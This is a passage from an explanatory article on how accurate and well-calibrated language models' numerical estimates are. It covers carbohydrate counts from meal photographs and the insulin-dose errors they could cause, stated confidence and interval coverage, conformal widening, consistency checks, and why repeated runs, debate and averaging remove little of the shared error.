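Asking several models doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The median of the four models' typical answers is also 28 grams, because three of them make the same mistake. Their mean is 39.5 grams, almost exactly right, but only because GPT-5.4's large overestimate cancels the three underestimates.

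The models made the same two kinds of error when naming foods. Gemini 3.1 Pro added non-existent "deli meat" to the cheese sandwich in 17.4% of its answers, and a majority vote of five independent runs would leave the meat out about 96% of the time. Claude called a Bakewell tart a "Linzer torte" in all 510 answers, so voting would not correct it. Street found misidentified food in 8 of the 13 photographs, though some of these mistakes would barely change the carbohydrate estimate.

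### How often the dose would be dangerous

For five photographs, Street had weighed the food or could read the carbohydrate content from a label. On these, 37% of GPT-5.4's answers and 12% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's would have caused a dose error of more than two units. 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers would have caused an error of more than five units, which Street associates with severe hypoglycaemia. Its worst answer would have led to an overdose of 11.3 units for a 34-gram meal, so its estimate must have been about 147 grams.

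How much a median would help depends on how the bad answers are spread across the photographs, which these percentages don't show. If 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to every photograph were off by more than five units, all in the same direction, a median of five runs would cut the rate to about 1.4%. Each photograph supplied about a fifth of the answers, so if all the bad answers came from one photograph, they would make up about 60% of the answers to it. The median would then be wrong on that photograph 68% of the time, and the overall rate would rise slightly, to about 14%.

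GPT-5.4's 37% probably includes a good deal of shared error, since its average answer for the sandwich alone was 3.4 units too high.

None of Claude's answers on the five photographs would have caused a dosing error of more than two units. But its answers for at least one photograph differed by as much as 13.6 units. Answers that are all within two units of the correct dose can differ by at most four, so that photograph must be one of the other eight, which had weaker reference values or none. Claude's good safety record therefore covers only the five meals that were easiest to measure.

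### The models' own confidence scores

A diabetes app usually shows its user one number, so the user can't tell whether it is typical of the model's answers or one of the extremes. An estimate of 484 grams, about the carbohydrate in 12 of Street's cheese sandwiches, might make an experienced user suspicious, but an estimate of 55 grams would seem normal for a meal.

Street's prompt also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each food item. The models gave a score every time, but the scores were almost unrelated to accuracy, so they would do little to help an app reject bad estimates. Unlike a confidence interval, a score also doesn't give a range in grams.

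| Model | Mean confidence | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | −0.14 |

Even the strongest of these correlations, −0.17, accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy. Claude's average error was 17.3 grams when its confidence was above 0.85 and 9.1 grams when its confidence was lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 86% of food items a confidence score above 0.9, so its scores do little to distinguish good estimates from bad ones. Claude's average score varied between photographs, from 0.65 for churros to 0.92 for crema catalana, a Spanish custard that Claude called crème brûlée every time.

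These correlations are less precise than the thousands of queries suggest. Street could measure accuracy on only nine meals, and the answers for each meal share much of their error, so a few different photographs might have changed the result. Even so, the results for these nine meals give an app developer no reason to trust the scores.

Street instead recommends asking the model three to five times and looking at the spread. That would often expose an unstable estimate like the one for the paella, but not the error on the sandwich. Street also suggests checking which foods the model has identified before using its estimate.

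### Weak reference values and missing human estimates

The quality of Street's reference values varied. Two came from packet labels and three from weighed or measured portions. For three more meals, including a roast dinner and a chilli con carne with rice, Street estimated the portions without weighing them and looked up the composition in US government data. The value for the churros was a visual estimate, so a model's apparent error on that photograph may partly come from the reference value. The four restaurant dishes, including the paella, had no reference value. These weak and missing values make the accuracy results less reliable, but they don't affect the results on run-to-run spread, which can be measured without a true value.

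Street didn't ask people to estimate the same meals. When a reader objected that the models can't be called unsafe without this comparison, Street replied that earlier studies had already shown people to be inaccurate, and that people's estimates generally vary less. *App-based automated meal analysis* supports the first point, citing errors of 20.9% to 71.0% in earlier studies. In one test on canteen meals, people with type 1 diabetes had an average error of 71.0%, compared with 44.3% for SNAQ, a commercial app that uses a phone's depth-sensing camera. The three models that answered 28 grams for the sandwich were 30% too low, well within the range of human error, while GPT-5.4's mean was 85% too high.

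The models' ranking may not apply to other tasks either. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* compared models on written descriptions of meals. ChatGPT's answers were the closest to the clinicians' values, and Claude's led to the largest dose errors.

Newer models have since replaced all four that Street tested. Diabettech's follow-up post *Almost AGI?* argues that the latest ones still haven't been shown to count carbohydrates better than people do. Street was submitting the preprint to *Diabetologia*, a medical journal, but no peer-reviewed version seems to have appeared by the end of November 2026. The preprint's practical conclusion agrees with the position of DTN-UK, a British diabetes technology network, which warns that general-purpose language models can't safely recommend insulin doses.

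### Two photographs of one meal

Street's repeated queries measure how answers to one photograph vary, but a user who photographs the same plate from another angle may get a different set of answers. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026) measured both kinds of variation in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*. They collected 20 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one meal. The camera angle differed in ten pairs, and the arrangement of the dishes differed in the other ten. They sent each photograph 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and asked for the meal's energy, carbohydrate, protein, fat, fibre and salt.

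Let *Y<sub>A</sub>* and *Y<sub>B</sub>* be single answers for photographs A and B, and let *μ<sub>A</sub>* and *μ<sub>B</sub>* be the model's average answers for them. If the requests are independent, the expected squared difference between the two answers is

$$E[(Y_A-Y_B)^2] = (\mu_A-\mu_B)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(Y_A) + \operatorname{Var}(Y_B)$$

The first term is the variation between photographs. The two variances are the variation within each photograph, which is the run-to-run spread.

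Suppose a model's answers average 60 grams for photograph A and 80 grams for photograph B, with a standard deviation of 10 grams for each. The expected squared difference between two single answers, one for each photograph, is 400 + 100 + 100 = 600, so they typically differ by about 24.5 grams. If the user asks 25 times about each photograph and averages the answers, each variance falls from 100 to 4. The expected squared difference is then 400 + 4 + 4 = 408, so the two averages still typically differ by about 20.2 grams, and further repetition cannot bring this below 20 grams.

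Repeated runs can't remove the difference between the photographs because every run on photograph A uses the same image. If the camera angle hides the depth of a bowl, it does so in all 25 runs. For someone who has only that photograph, the effect of the angle is part of the shared error, which neither a median nor a mean removes.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's answers varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o. The two models' answers varied by similar amounts when given the same photograph repeatedly, but GPT-5.1's varied more from one photograph to another. GPT-4o's estimates changed more when the dishes moved than when the camera did, while GPT-5.1's were about equally sensitive to both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the newer model may respond more to small visual details, but they didn't test this. Energy estimates varied least relative to their size, and carbohydrate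 and protein estimates varied less than those of nutrients that are hard to see, such as salt.

The study didn't compare any estimate with a true value, so it can't show which model, or which photograph in a pair, gave more accurate estimates. It covers only 20 meals, and two of its three authors hold shares in a company that hopes to sell the technology.

### Changing the input instead of repeating it

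Wang and colleagues propose taking several photographs of a meal as well as repeating the request. Suppose that the model's average answer varies between photographs of the same meal with a standard deviation of 10 grams, and that repeated answers about any one photograph also have a standard deviation of 10 grams. The average of six requests about one photograph then has a standard deviation of 10.8 grams. Spreading the six requests evenly over three photographs reduces this to 7.1 grams, and over six photographs to 5.8 grams. However, the user has to take more pictures, and averaging does not remove errors common to all of them, such as underestimating thick-sliced bread from every angle.

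Removing that error requires information that the photograph doesn't contain. *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5* describes an experiment by Tecce and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4o's average error was 18.1% when it was given moderate information about the meal and 13.7% when it was given full details of the ingredients. For Street's sandwich, the number of slices and the carbohydrate figure on the packet are enough to calculate the total without a photograph.

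Portion size is another common source of error. According to the NutriDish paper, Johansen and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o was systematically biased on mixed meals and on foods with nothing beside them to show their size. *Validity and Reliability of Photo-Based AI Estimates of Meal Calories and Macronutrients* suggests that markers in the picture may improve accuracy. One reader of Street's post photographs every meal on the same plate, 19.8 centimetres across and 4.8 deep, and reports more consistent estimates but gives no figures. The reader suggests that adding the plate's dimensions to the prompt might improve them further.

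NutriDish, a carbohydrate-counting system, combines several of these measures, including reference objects in the picture and a standard way of taking the photograph. On 150 food items from a range of cuisines, its average error was 5.9 grams, or 22.1%, and it was substantially more accurate than ChatGPT-5. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the better photographs from the effect of the specialised software.

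## Whether a model can flag its own bad numbers

The simplest way to look for signs that an estimate is unreliable, without knowing the true value, is to ask the model how sure it is. On Street's meal photographs, the models' confidence scores were almost unrelated to accuracy. A stated interval is more informative than a score. If a model gives a 90% interval of 30,000 to 50,000 litres for a factory's daily water use, the reader learns both how large the error is likely to be and how often to expect a larger one. Researchers test such intervals by their coverage, the share of questions on which the interval contains the true value. For 90% intervals, coverage should be 90%.

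### Stated intervals on Fermi questions

Epstein and colleagues used the Science Olympiad questions to build FermiEval, which tests the confidence intervals that models give. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model for intervals at four confidence levels, from 90% to 99.8%. Each reply could include brief reasoning but had to end with two whole numbers, *L* and *U*, for an interval from 10<sup>*L*</sup> to 10<sup>*U*</sup>.

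On average, the 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. Coverage stayed roughly the same at every confidence level requested. Three open models were also overconfident.

Rounding in the answer key probably causes some of the misses. The key gives only powers of ten, and the prompt allowed a model to name a single power as its whole interval, so a small rounding difference could count as a miss. But rounding doesn't explain why coverage failed to rise, because a model can allow for it at the 99.8% level by adding one power of ten at each end of the interval.

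Epstein and colleagues also tried building intervals from token probabilities instead of asking the model to write them. They asked GPT-4o mini for the exponent alone and read the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. Software then collected exponents, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeded the requested confidence. Suppose the model gives a probability of 50% to the exponent 5, 30% to 6, 15% to 4, 3% to 9 and 2% to 3. The first three add up to 95%, so the 90% interval runs from 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup>. The 99% interval requires all five and runs from 10<sup>3</sup> to 10<sup>9</sup>.

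| Requested confidence | Coverage of written intervals | Coverage from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

With 500 test questions, chance could explain the dip at 95% in the written intervals, but the gain from token probabilities is much too large to be chance. Using token probabilities requires no questions with known answers and almost no extra computing, but it still leaves ten misses in 100 where the reader expects one. It also works only if the provider reveals enough token probabilities, which the other two companies' interfaces did not.

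### Intervals from newer models

The commercial models tested in FermiEval were small and are now old. Newer and larger models do better in some tests, but their confidence intervals are still too narrow.

Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical forecasts, such as the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply. The models could search a collection of news articles first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the correct answer most often, at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4% and GPT-5.4's at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2's did so least often, at 61.5%. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, so they were least reliable for large quantities, where an error of scale is easiest to miss.

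These intervals did carry some information, since all the models tended to give wider ones on questions where their estimates were further off. Three of the models also widened their intervals when Qin and Andriushchenko raised the requested confidence from 80% to 95%, though not by enough. Naming a confidence level also helped. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3% when the prompt asked for a 90% interval and 68.2% when it didn't give a percentage.

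Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found much lower coverage. They asked 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and requested 95% intervals. Coverage ranged from 9% to 44%. Claude Opus 4.5's typical estimate was about 23% off, which is good for a Fermi question, but its intervals contained the true value 43% of the time. More reasoning effort brought no consistent improvement. The wording may have lowered coverage, because the sample prompt uses the phrase "95% confidence interval", which in survey research usually refers to sampling error alone, and that error is small in a large survey.

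An interval can miss the true value because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place, and widening it a little fixes only the first problem. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse data, found mostly the first problem. GPT-6 Astra's 95% intervals covered 46% of the true values, and across 12 models, 72% of the intervals that missed were reasonably well centred but too narrow. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) found the second problem when eight models predicted the performance of algorithms. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times wider than the true ones, but the median model's ranges covered only 13.9% of the true values, compared with 36.5% for randomly chosen ranges.

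Models also overrate their chance of success on tasks with no numerical answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its stated chance of resolving a conjecture averaged 62%, but it resolved 10% of them.

### The perception-tunnel hypothesis

Epstein and colleagues offer an explanation for the flat coverage, which they call the perception tunnel. Suppose that everything a model has learned implies some distribution of possible answers to a question. According to the hypothesis, each run uses only a slice of that distribution and treats the slice as the whole. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, *β*, but its position is random. If the full distribution is well calibrated and the requested confidence is 1 − *α*, then

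$$\text{coverage} = \beta\,(1-\alpha)$$

With a slice of 65%, coverage would be 58.5% for a 90% interval, 61.8% for a 95% interval and 64.4% for a 99% interval, and it could not exceed 65% at any confidence level. GPT-4o mini's coverage was 63%, 59% and 64%, respectively.

Reasoning could lead a model to state an interval that covers only part of its uncertainty. If it starts on the coffee question by assuming two cups per delegate, its interval will reflect its uncertainty about other quantities, such as the number of delegates, but not about the two cups. In another run, the model may start from the catering budget and state a different but equally narrow interval. The better coverage from token probabilities fits this explanation, since that method reads the distribution before the model has written any reasoning.

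The flat coverage rules out the explanation that errors follow a normal distribution and the model makes every interval too narrow by the same factor. If that were true, a model whose 90% intervals covered the true value 63% of the time would reach about 71% with its 95% intervals and 84% with its 99% intervals. The flat coverage is still consistent with a simpler explanation, that the model writes much the same interval whatever percentage the prompt specifies.

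Repeated runs could separate the two. If the slices fall at random, both ends of the interval should rise and fall together from run to run. The user could ask many times, take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends, and get a correct 90% interval without knowing any true values. If each slice covers 65% of the full distribution, for example, a single lower end can fall anywhere from the 3rd to the 38th percentile of that distribution, but the 5th percentile of many lower ends matches the distribution's own 5th percentile. Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for a slice of any size if the hypothesis is true, but report no experiment testing it.

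The hypothesis also predicts that the larger the slice, the less it can vary between runs, so stable intervals should come with good coverage and unstable ones with poor coverage. A model whose intervals hardly change between runs but still miss a third of the answers would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. Nobody seems to have checked this with intervals, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern in five models' single estimates.

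The tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones must come from the full distribution, because random slices would not favour one direction. But it is weaker evidence, because even a well-calibrated estimator will usually overestimate the quantities that turn out to be unusually small.

### Widening intervals with the help of known answers

Conformal adjustment measures how far a model's intervals miss on questions with known answers, then widens new intervals to match. It doesn't require a theory of why the intervals are too narrow. Epstein and colleagues apply it to the exponents, so both the misses and the widening are in orders of magnitude.

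1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, similar to the ones the model will face later, and ask the model for an interval on each.
2. Score each interval by how far the true exponent *y* lies outside it: *s* = max(*L* − *y*, *y* − *U*). The score is zero or negative if the interval contains the answer.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k*, where *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up. Call this score *q*.
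4. For each new question, replace the stated interval with one from *L* − *q* to *U* + *q*.

Suppose someone has 99 questions with known answers and wants 90% coverage, so *k* is 90. For one question, the model's interval is 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup>. The score is 3 if the true value is 10<sup>9</sup> and −1 if it is 10<sup>5</sup>. If the 90th of the 99 sorted scores is 3, they would widen every new interval by three orders of magnitude on each side. An interval of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> litres for a factory's daily water use would become 10 to 10<sup>9</sup> litres.

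If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, in which case the adjusted interval contains the answer. Ties can only raise this chance. The guarantee holds regardless of how the model produced its intervals or how bad they were.

On the FermiEval test questions, the adjustment brought all three models close to the requested coverage. Wider intervals are less informative, so Epstein and colleagues also used the Winkler score, which penalises both width and misses. If the true value lies *d* orders of magnitude outside the interval, the score is

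$$W = (U - L) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,d$$

Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, each order of magnitude by which the answer falls outside the interval adds 20 points. The original interval of 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>6</sup> scores 2 if the answer is 10<sup>5</sup> and 62 if it is 10<sup>9</sup>, while the widened interval scores 8 in both cases. The adjustment lowered the three models' average score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. Reading token probabilities lowered GPT-4o mini's score at 95% and 99% but raised it from 27.9 to 33.3 at 90%, because the extra width added more points than it removed by preventing misses.

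An interval from a bucketful to about 400 Olympic swimming pools is useless to the factory's owner as an estimate, but it does show how little the model can be trusted on this kind of question, which was not apparent from the original interval. The interval has to widen on both sides because the known answers show how large the model's shared error usually is, but not its direction on a new question.

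The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, not to each one. Suppose 80% of the questions are about everyday objects and 20% are about astronomy. If coverage is 100% on the everyday questions and 50% on the astronomy questions, the average is 90%, which meets the guarantee even though half of the astronomy intervals are wrong. Using the same *q* for every question also widens the intervals on easy questions as much as those on hard ones.

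Hobor and colleagues used a version that deals with the second problem by widening each interval in proportion to its stated width. This brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model and subject. The new interval extends *q* times the original width on either side of the estimate, and *q* was typically between 2 and 5. The paper describes this as widening the intervals 2 to 5 times, but its formula makes them 4 to 10 times as wide. This version can't help when a model gives a single value as its interval, because the width being multiplied is zero.

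Both versions need known answers to similar questions. A correction learned from Science Olympiad questions is not guaranteed to work for hospital budgets. There must also be enough questions for position *k* to exist. A 90% interval needs at least nine questions, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for each model and subject, which is slightly too few for the 95% intervals in their study. Someone with a single unusual question often has no similar ones to learn from.

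### Answers in the form of probability distributions

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked models for a complete probability distribution, such as a normal distribution with a stated mean and standard deviation, rather than just the two ends of an interval. Their 178 questions concern statistics they calculated from three real datasets, covering jobs, company finance and the health of Americans. Most of the statistics apply to groups they defined with randomly chosen conditions, for example the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Few of these figures are likely to appear in print, so a model usually has to estimate them.

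Renda and colleagues compared each model's estimate with one calculated from a few randomly chosen people, jobs or companies in the group. The table shows how often the estimate from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was closer to the true value.

| Subject | Against a sample of 5 | Against a sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 37% | 9% |
| Company finance | 51% | 51% |
| Health | 74% | 38% |

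Overall, the models' distributions were about as informative as five real observations. That is poor for a standalone estimate but useful when combined with data. When Renda and colleagues updated o4-mini's distribution with five observations, the result was closer to the truth than the five observations alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

The models' stated uncertainty was a poor guide to the size of their errors. A model's wider distributions tended to have larger errors on health statistics, but not reliably on jobs or company finance. The models were overconfident about health and finance but underconfident about jobs, so no single correction would suit all three. They also tended to overestimate in every subject, and a wider distribution can allow for that error but not remove it. Changing the temperature, the reasoning effort or the way of asking made no important difference.

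Renda and colleagues left Llama 3.1 8B out of their main accuracy comparison because it misread the instructions about units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. Their prompt includes warnings about two such mistakes. One is to answer 3,500,000 instead of 3.5 when the units are millions of dollars. The other is to enter the median itself for a log-normal distribution, which requires the median's natural logarithm. If the intended median is 30 dollars, entering 30 instead of ln 30 (about 3.4) gives a median of about 10 trillion dollars.

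Readers can't detect such a mistake from the stated uncertainty. If the model also enters a typical spread of 0.3, its 95% interval runs from roughly 6 trillion to 20 trillion dollars. The same spread around the intended median gives an interval from 16 to 55 dollars, which looks equally precise.

### Checks that need no answer key

Some errors can be found without knowing the true values, because two of a model's answers contradict each other. DanRKAlex (2026) tested this with birds in *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*. Biologists group species into genera, genera into families and families into orders, so a genus can't contain more species than its family, or a family more than its order. In separate sessions, DanRKAlex asked six models for low, middle and high estimates of how many species various groups contain. If a model puts 400 species in a genus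 and 250 in the family that includes it, at least one number is wrong.

The test found only two such contradictions, both from Claude Haiku 4.5. A milder fault was more common. Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini sometimes treated a genus and its family as the same size. The two can be the same size when a family has only one genus, but DanRKAlex read the models' reasoning and judged that the models had confused the two levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 didn't make this mistake.

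Answers can satisfy the check and still be wrong. *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, another write-up of the same test, reports that Sonnet 5 was both consistent and right in 22 of 28 cases and Opus in 19. Neither model broke the size rule, so the check would have flagged none of their remaining cases. The weaker models tended to give numbers that were too low for groups with extinct species, and a low number for a genus can never exceed the number for its family. With 54 questions per model, the test is too small to rank the best models. DanRKAlex estimates that separating Sonnet 5 from Opus would take more than 3,000 questions.

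The closer the limit is to the true value, the smaller the errors the check can catch. If a genus has 50 species and its family has 250, an estimate for the genus must be more than five times too high before it contradicts a correct estimate for the family. If a model makes both numbers 100 times too high, the check misses the error. The check is therefore best at catching mistakes that affect only one of the answers, such as a wrong unit or a misread question.

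The same approach works for other quantities. A factory can't use more water than its town supplies, and its yearly use should be about 365 times its daily use if it runs every day. Repeated runs help to identify the cause of a contradiction. If two single answers contradict each other but the medians of five runs don't, one of the single answers was probably an outlier. If the medians also contradict each other, at least one of them is probably wrong because of an error shared across runs.

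DanRKAlex's results also show how an average can make a model's confidence look more useful than it is. GPT-4o was the best calibrated model on one common measure because it stated nearly the same confidence for every answer, and that figure happened to match its overall accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated by this measure, but a reader can't use that confidence to identify the 40% of answers that are wrong.

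### Several estimates in one reply

Asking for several estimates in one reply seems like an easy way to get both a median and a measure of spread. Jhang tested this in a preregistered experiment, making the analysis plan public before collecting data. Four models answered two kinds of probability problem with exact solutions. In the updating problems, they combined a base rate with new evidence. In the framing problems, they calculated an overall success rate for two groups, once from the groups' success rates and once from their failure rates. The two answers should match, so any gap between them is an error.

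The table gives the average results in percentage points.

| Request | Error on updating | Error on framing | Gap between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One answer after working through the arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking the models to weight their estimates raised all three figures by 2 to 4 points compared with asking for estimates alone. The weighted averaging itself did no harm, since the results changed by less than 0.07 points when Jhang gave the estimates in those same replies equal weight. The request for weights must therefore have changed the estimates the models wrote.

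Compared with one direct answer, the weighted estimates doubled the error on updating but reduced it on framing. That reduction came mostly from one model, Gemma 4, whose error fell by 31.5 points. When Jhang left out one model at a time, the average effect on framing error ranged from a fall of 10.2 points to a rise of 2.8. A single answer with the arithmetic written out was the most accurate in every column. These problems have a formula, and their answers can't exceed 100%, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on Fermi questions or whether it would catch wild outliers.

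Five estimates in one reply are not equivalent to five separate runs, because each estimate depends on the ones before it. If the model confuses litres with millilitres in the first estimate, the error is already in the text when it writes the other four, so it may repeat the mistake. With separate runs, the model would have a new chance to avoid it each time.

Suppose 10% of runs make a mistake of this kind, always in the same direction. The median of five separate runs is then wildly wrong about 0.9% of the time. If a model instead gives five estimates in one reply, and the other four repeat the mistake whenever the first makes it, their median is wildly wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single answer.

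The spread of the five numbers is unreliable for the same reason. A model that has just written 40 million may follow it with 35, 38, 42 and 45 million, which look like independent guesses that agree. Some replies also contain fewer than five numbers, as did 58 of 350 replies to a request for five weighted estimates in an earlier, exploratory part of Jhang's study.

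## Why thirty runs of one model removed under 2% of the error

When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined thirty runs of the same model on the realFP questions, the error was typically only 1.7% smaller than that of a single run. Combining that many runs ought to cancel a good deal of error, since one run's mistakes can't influence another's. To find out why it didn't, they split each error into parts and measured how much of it differs from run to run.

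### The three parts of an error

Let *e<sub>jk</sub>* be the log error of run *k* on question *j*. Then

$$e_{jk} = \mu + c_j + u_{jk}$$

The first term, *μ*, is the model's overall bias, which is its average log error across all questions. The second, *c<sub>j</sub>*, is the extra error the model makes on question *j* in every run. These two terms add up to the shared error. The third, *u<sub>jk</sub>*, is the deviation specific to run *k*, which averages zero on each question.

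Suppose a model's answers are 0.3 orders of magnitude too high on average, but 1.5 orders too high on one question. Then *μ* is 0.3, and *c<sub>j</sub>* for that question is 1.2. A run on that question that is 1.9 orders too high has a deviation of 0.4.

Taking a mean, median or trimmed mean of the log errors leaves *μ* + *c<sub>j</sub>* unchanged, so more runs can shrink only the third term. If the deviations are symmetric, the combined estimate in this example approaches about 32 times the true value, which is 1.5 orders of magnitude too high.

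### The effective number of runs

Let *A* be the variance of *c<sub>j</sub>* across questions and *B* the average variance between runs on the same question. If the runs are independent, the expected squared log error of the mean of *N* runs is

$$\mu^2 + A + \frac{B}{N}$$

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of the variance that repetition can't reduce:

$$\rho = \frac{A}{A+B}$$

It is 1 if a model's runs on a question never differ, and 0 if its average error is the same on every question. The median across the 15 models was 0.906.

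The effective number of runs is the number of runs with completely unrelated errors that would reduce the variance as much as *N* actual runs do:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Thirty runs are worth 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 30 / 27.27 = 1.10 independent runs. Five runs are worth 1.08, and an unlimited number would be worth 1/*ρ*, or 1.104. The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling, where a researcher learns less from interviewing people in the same neighbourhood than from interviewing the same number of people across a country.

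The intraclass correlation depends on the questions as well as the model. A program that answered roughly 1,000 to every question would have a *ρ* close to 1 on realFP, because the true values span 119 orders of magnitude and its error would vary just as widely. A high *ρ* may therefore reflect similar uninformed guesses on every run rather than firm but mistaken knowledge. On the marble questions, whose true values are much closer together, the median *ρ* was lower, at 0.763.

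Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to majority votes in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*. They note that runs can be independent on each problem and still be right or wrong together across a set of problems, because some problems are easier for the model than others. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 32 runs gave 96% to 98% of the effective number that unlimited runs would give.

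### Thirty runs against one

The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, with each error capped at five. The combined estimates are geometric means. The last column shows the error that thirty combined runs would have had if the model's errors on each question had been the same size but equally likely to be too high or too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič simulated this by giving each error a random sign.

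| Model | *ρ* | One run | Thirty runs | Thirty runs with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.84 | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.92 | 1.86 | 1.82 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.99 | 2.03 | 2.04 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 2.08 | 2.07 | 0.45 |
| Marin 8B | 0.81 | 2.50 | 2.37 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 2.88 | 2.79 | 0.65 |

Taking the geometric mean of thirty runs reduced the error by a median of 1.7% across the 15 models, and by 5.4% at most. If the runs had erred high or low at random, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. For a model with an average error of 2.3 orders of magnitude, a 1.7% reduction means the typical miss falls from a factor of about 200 to about 180. The reduction was distinguishable from chance for 12 models, while Llama 3.3 70B did no better with thirty runs than with one. Taking the median instead of the geometric mean gave a typical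 reduction of 1.0%. On the Science Olympiad questions, the geometric mean also gave 1.0%.

The runs were as independent as averaging requires, but they were centered on the wrong number, so combining them left most of the error in place. After subtracting the average error on each question, Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no correlation between the runs in a group, with values from −0.010 to +0.032 across the models. They also built artificial groups by drawing runs at random from the roughly 350 available for each question. The real groups' errors were typically within 0.005 orders of magnitude of the artificial groups' errors.

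The reduction is even smaller than the effective number of runs suggests. With a *ρ* of 0.906, thirty runs remove about 9% of the variance, but the table measures the average size of the error. Taking the geometric mean reduces that size only on questions where some runs are too high and others too low. If four runs are 1.8, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.2 orders of magnitude too high, their average error is 2.0 orders, and their geometric mean is also 2.0 orders too high.

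In a second paper, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) counted how often ten of the models came within a factor of ten of the truth. A single run did so on 31.6% of the realFP questions, the geometric mean of thirty runs on 33.4%, and at least one of the thirty runs on 57.3%. The thirty runs therefore often included a good answer, but neither a mean nor a median can pick it out when most of the other runs are wrong in the same direction.

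*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, estimating the views of particular groups of people. Sampling one model repeatedly brought only modest gains, which the paper attributes to how little the model's answers vary. A single estimate from a model was still about as accurate as the average of three to five people's own labels, so an estimate may be useful even if repetition does little to improve it.

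### Debate produces agreement without much accuracy

Fortuna and Bertalanič also let groups of five runs from the same model read each other's answers and revise twice. The range covered by the middle half of the answers shrank by 93%, from a factor of about 1.6 to about 1.03. For 12 of the 15 models, three or more of the five runs ended with the same number on at least half of the questions.

Combining five runs reduced the average error from 2.281 orders of magnitude to 2.251, and debate reduced it to 2.233. The total reduction was 2.1%, for fifteen times the computation. Debate improved the combined estimates of eight models and worsened those of four. The variance of *c<sub>j</sub>* fell by less than 1%.

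Debate was also poor at removing outliers. The variance within a group, which depends heavily on the occasional extreme answer, typically fell by only 20%. The ordinary answers moved closer together, but many of the extreme ones stayed where they were.

A second experiment separated the effect of reading other answers from that of trying again. Models that saw only their own previous answer reduced their error by 0.029 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.021 for models that saw the others' answers, a difference small enough to be chance. But the spread of the answers roughly doubled when models revised alone, and fell by 78% when they saw the others' answers. So the models converged because they saw each other's answers, while the small gain in accuracy came from trying again. The parsing fault that showed some runs the wrong figures doesn't explain the result, since leaving out the affected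 groups only changed the total reduction in error from 2.1% to 2.2%.

### Changing the model, the prompt or the information

If the shared error is the obstacle, a remedy has to change *μ* or *c<sub>j</sub>*. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried several remedies. Negative numbers in the table are improvements in the combined estimate, measured in orders of magnitude.

| Change | Compared with | Effect on error | Statistically significant |
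|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing five models of similar accuracy | The same models' separate groups | −0.142 | Yes |
| Mixing five models of similar accuracy | The best of those groups | −0.035 | No |
| A different solution template for each run | One template for all | −0.104 | Not after correction for multiple tests |
| Temperature of 1.0 | Temperature of 0.4 | −0.005 | No |
| Skipping one layer of the model | The normal model | −0.276 | Yes, in a small test |
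| Software multiplies the factors | The model gives its own estimate | +0.540 | Yes |
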